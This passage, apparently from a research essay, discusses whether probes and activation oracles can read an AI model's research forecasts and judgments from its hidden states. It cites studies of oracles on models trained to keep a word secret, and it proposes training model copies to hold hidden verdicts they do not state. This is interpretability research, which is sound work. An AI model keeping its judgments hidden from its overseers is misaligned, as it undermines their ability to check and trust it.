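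Forecasts of rare successes would remain hard to check. Telling a true success rate of 0.10 from one of 0.05 takes about 140 resolved forecasts, if the difference has to be twice the standard error. If an evaluator values full success at 100, that difference changes a proposal's score by 5 points, which could easily reverse a ranking. A probe can therefore seem well calibrated overall and still be unreliable for the ambitious projects where its estimates matter most.

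People's weights may also not be fixed. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, score every proposal on six shared criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. They then fit each researcher's choices with a formula of this form:

preference for X over Y = w·(s_X − s_Y) + adjustments from rules

The vectors s_X and s_Y hold the two proposals' scores on the criteria, and w holds the researcher's weights. Two people can accept the same scores and still prefer different proposals, as researchers A and B do.

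Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals. Some preferred opposite proposals in the same pair, and fixed weights couldn't reproduce all of these disagreements. The researchers' choices also depended on context, which the method represents with conditional rules, such as one that counts novelty only when the proposal supports its claim to be new. This suggests that a list of weights set in advance will miss part of how an expert judges. Fitting rules to the expert's choices can recover some of what the weights miss, but a rule fitted to 15 comparisons can easily fail on the next proposal.

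Researchers can check that a person's weights are consistent with their choices, but no later event shows that a partial tool was worth 5 rather than 15.

### Whether hidden states add anything

A probe is useful only if it beats simpler sources, starting with the model's own stated forecast. On factual questions, hidden states often contain extra information. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) built a difference-of-means direction from 50 labelled questions. This direction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer's words.

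This direction would probably need new labels to work for research forecasts. In two of the three small models that Armstrong and colleagues compared, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular. A direction from science questions transferred to some school subjects but not to misconceptions.

Kanke's published experiments would make a better test. An open model could read each registered plan, and a probe could predict from the model's hidden states whether the plan's event occurred. The probe would have to beat the model's written forecast and a classifier given only the plan's wording, which could do well by using the strictness of the event's criterion. Among sound experiments, events that required a confidence interval to pass a threshold occurred 22% of the time, compared with 45% for those with a plain threshold. All the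 plans for one paper would have to go in either the training set or the test set, because agents often proposed the same experiment. No one has yet run this test, so it is unknown whether hidden states add information beyond written forecasts about research.

An activation oracle might seem more suitable than a probe for a judgment with several parts. The oracle is a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in words. Instead of reading a single score, someone could ask the oracle which outcomes the other model expects from debate and how much that model values them.

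Activation oracles give answers without a reliable sign of how far to trust them. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models that had learned to keep a word secret. The oracles named the word correctly in 17% to 65% of samples. An oracle's stated numerical confidence was not a useful signal. In one example it was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. Confidence can also be measured by asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer comes up, which gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The most accurate method was to have the oracle score each of the 20 possible words, which for one oracle was more than twice as accurate as its free answers.

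Oracles do better when they choose from a list of answers than when they answer freely, and an ordinary probe could also be trained on questions with a fixed list. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways of measuring an oracle's confidence but didn't compare oracles with probes, so their results don't show which of the two reads hidden states better.

An oracle's confidence also differs from the model's because it estimates whether the oracle has read the model correctly. A calibrated oracle could therefore be 95% sure that a model rates debate as promising even when the model is wrong about debate. Researchers could check such readings by adapting the secret-word method. They could train copies of a model to favour or reject particular approaches without saying so, then test whether an oracle or a probe recovers each hidden verdict. Researchers would know which verdict each copy was trained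 to hold, but they would still not know whether that verdict was right.
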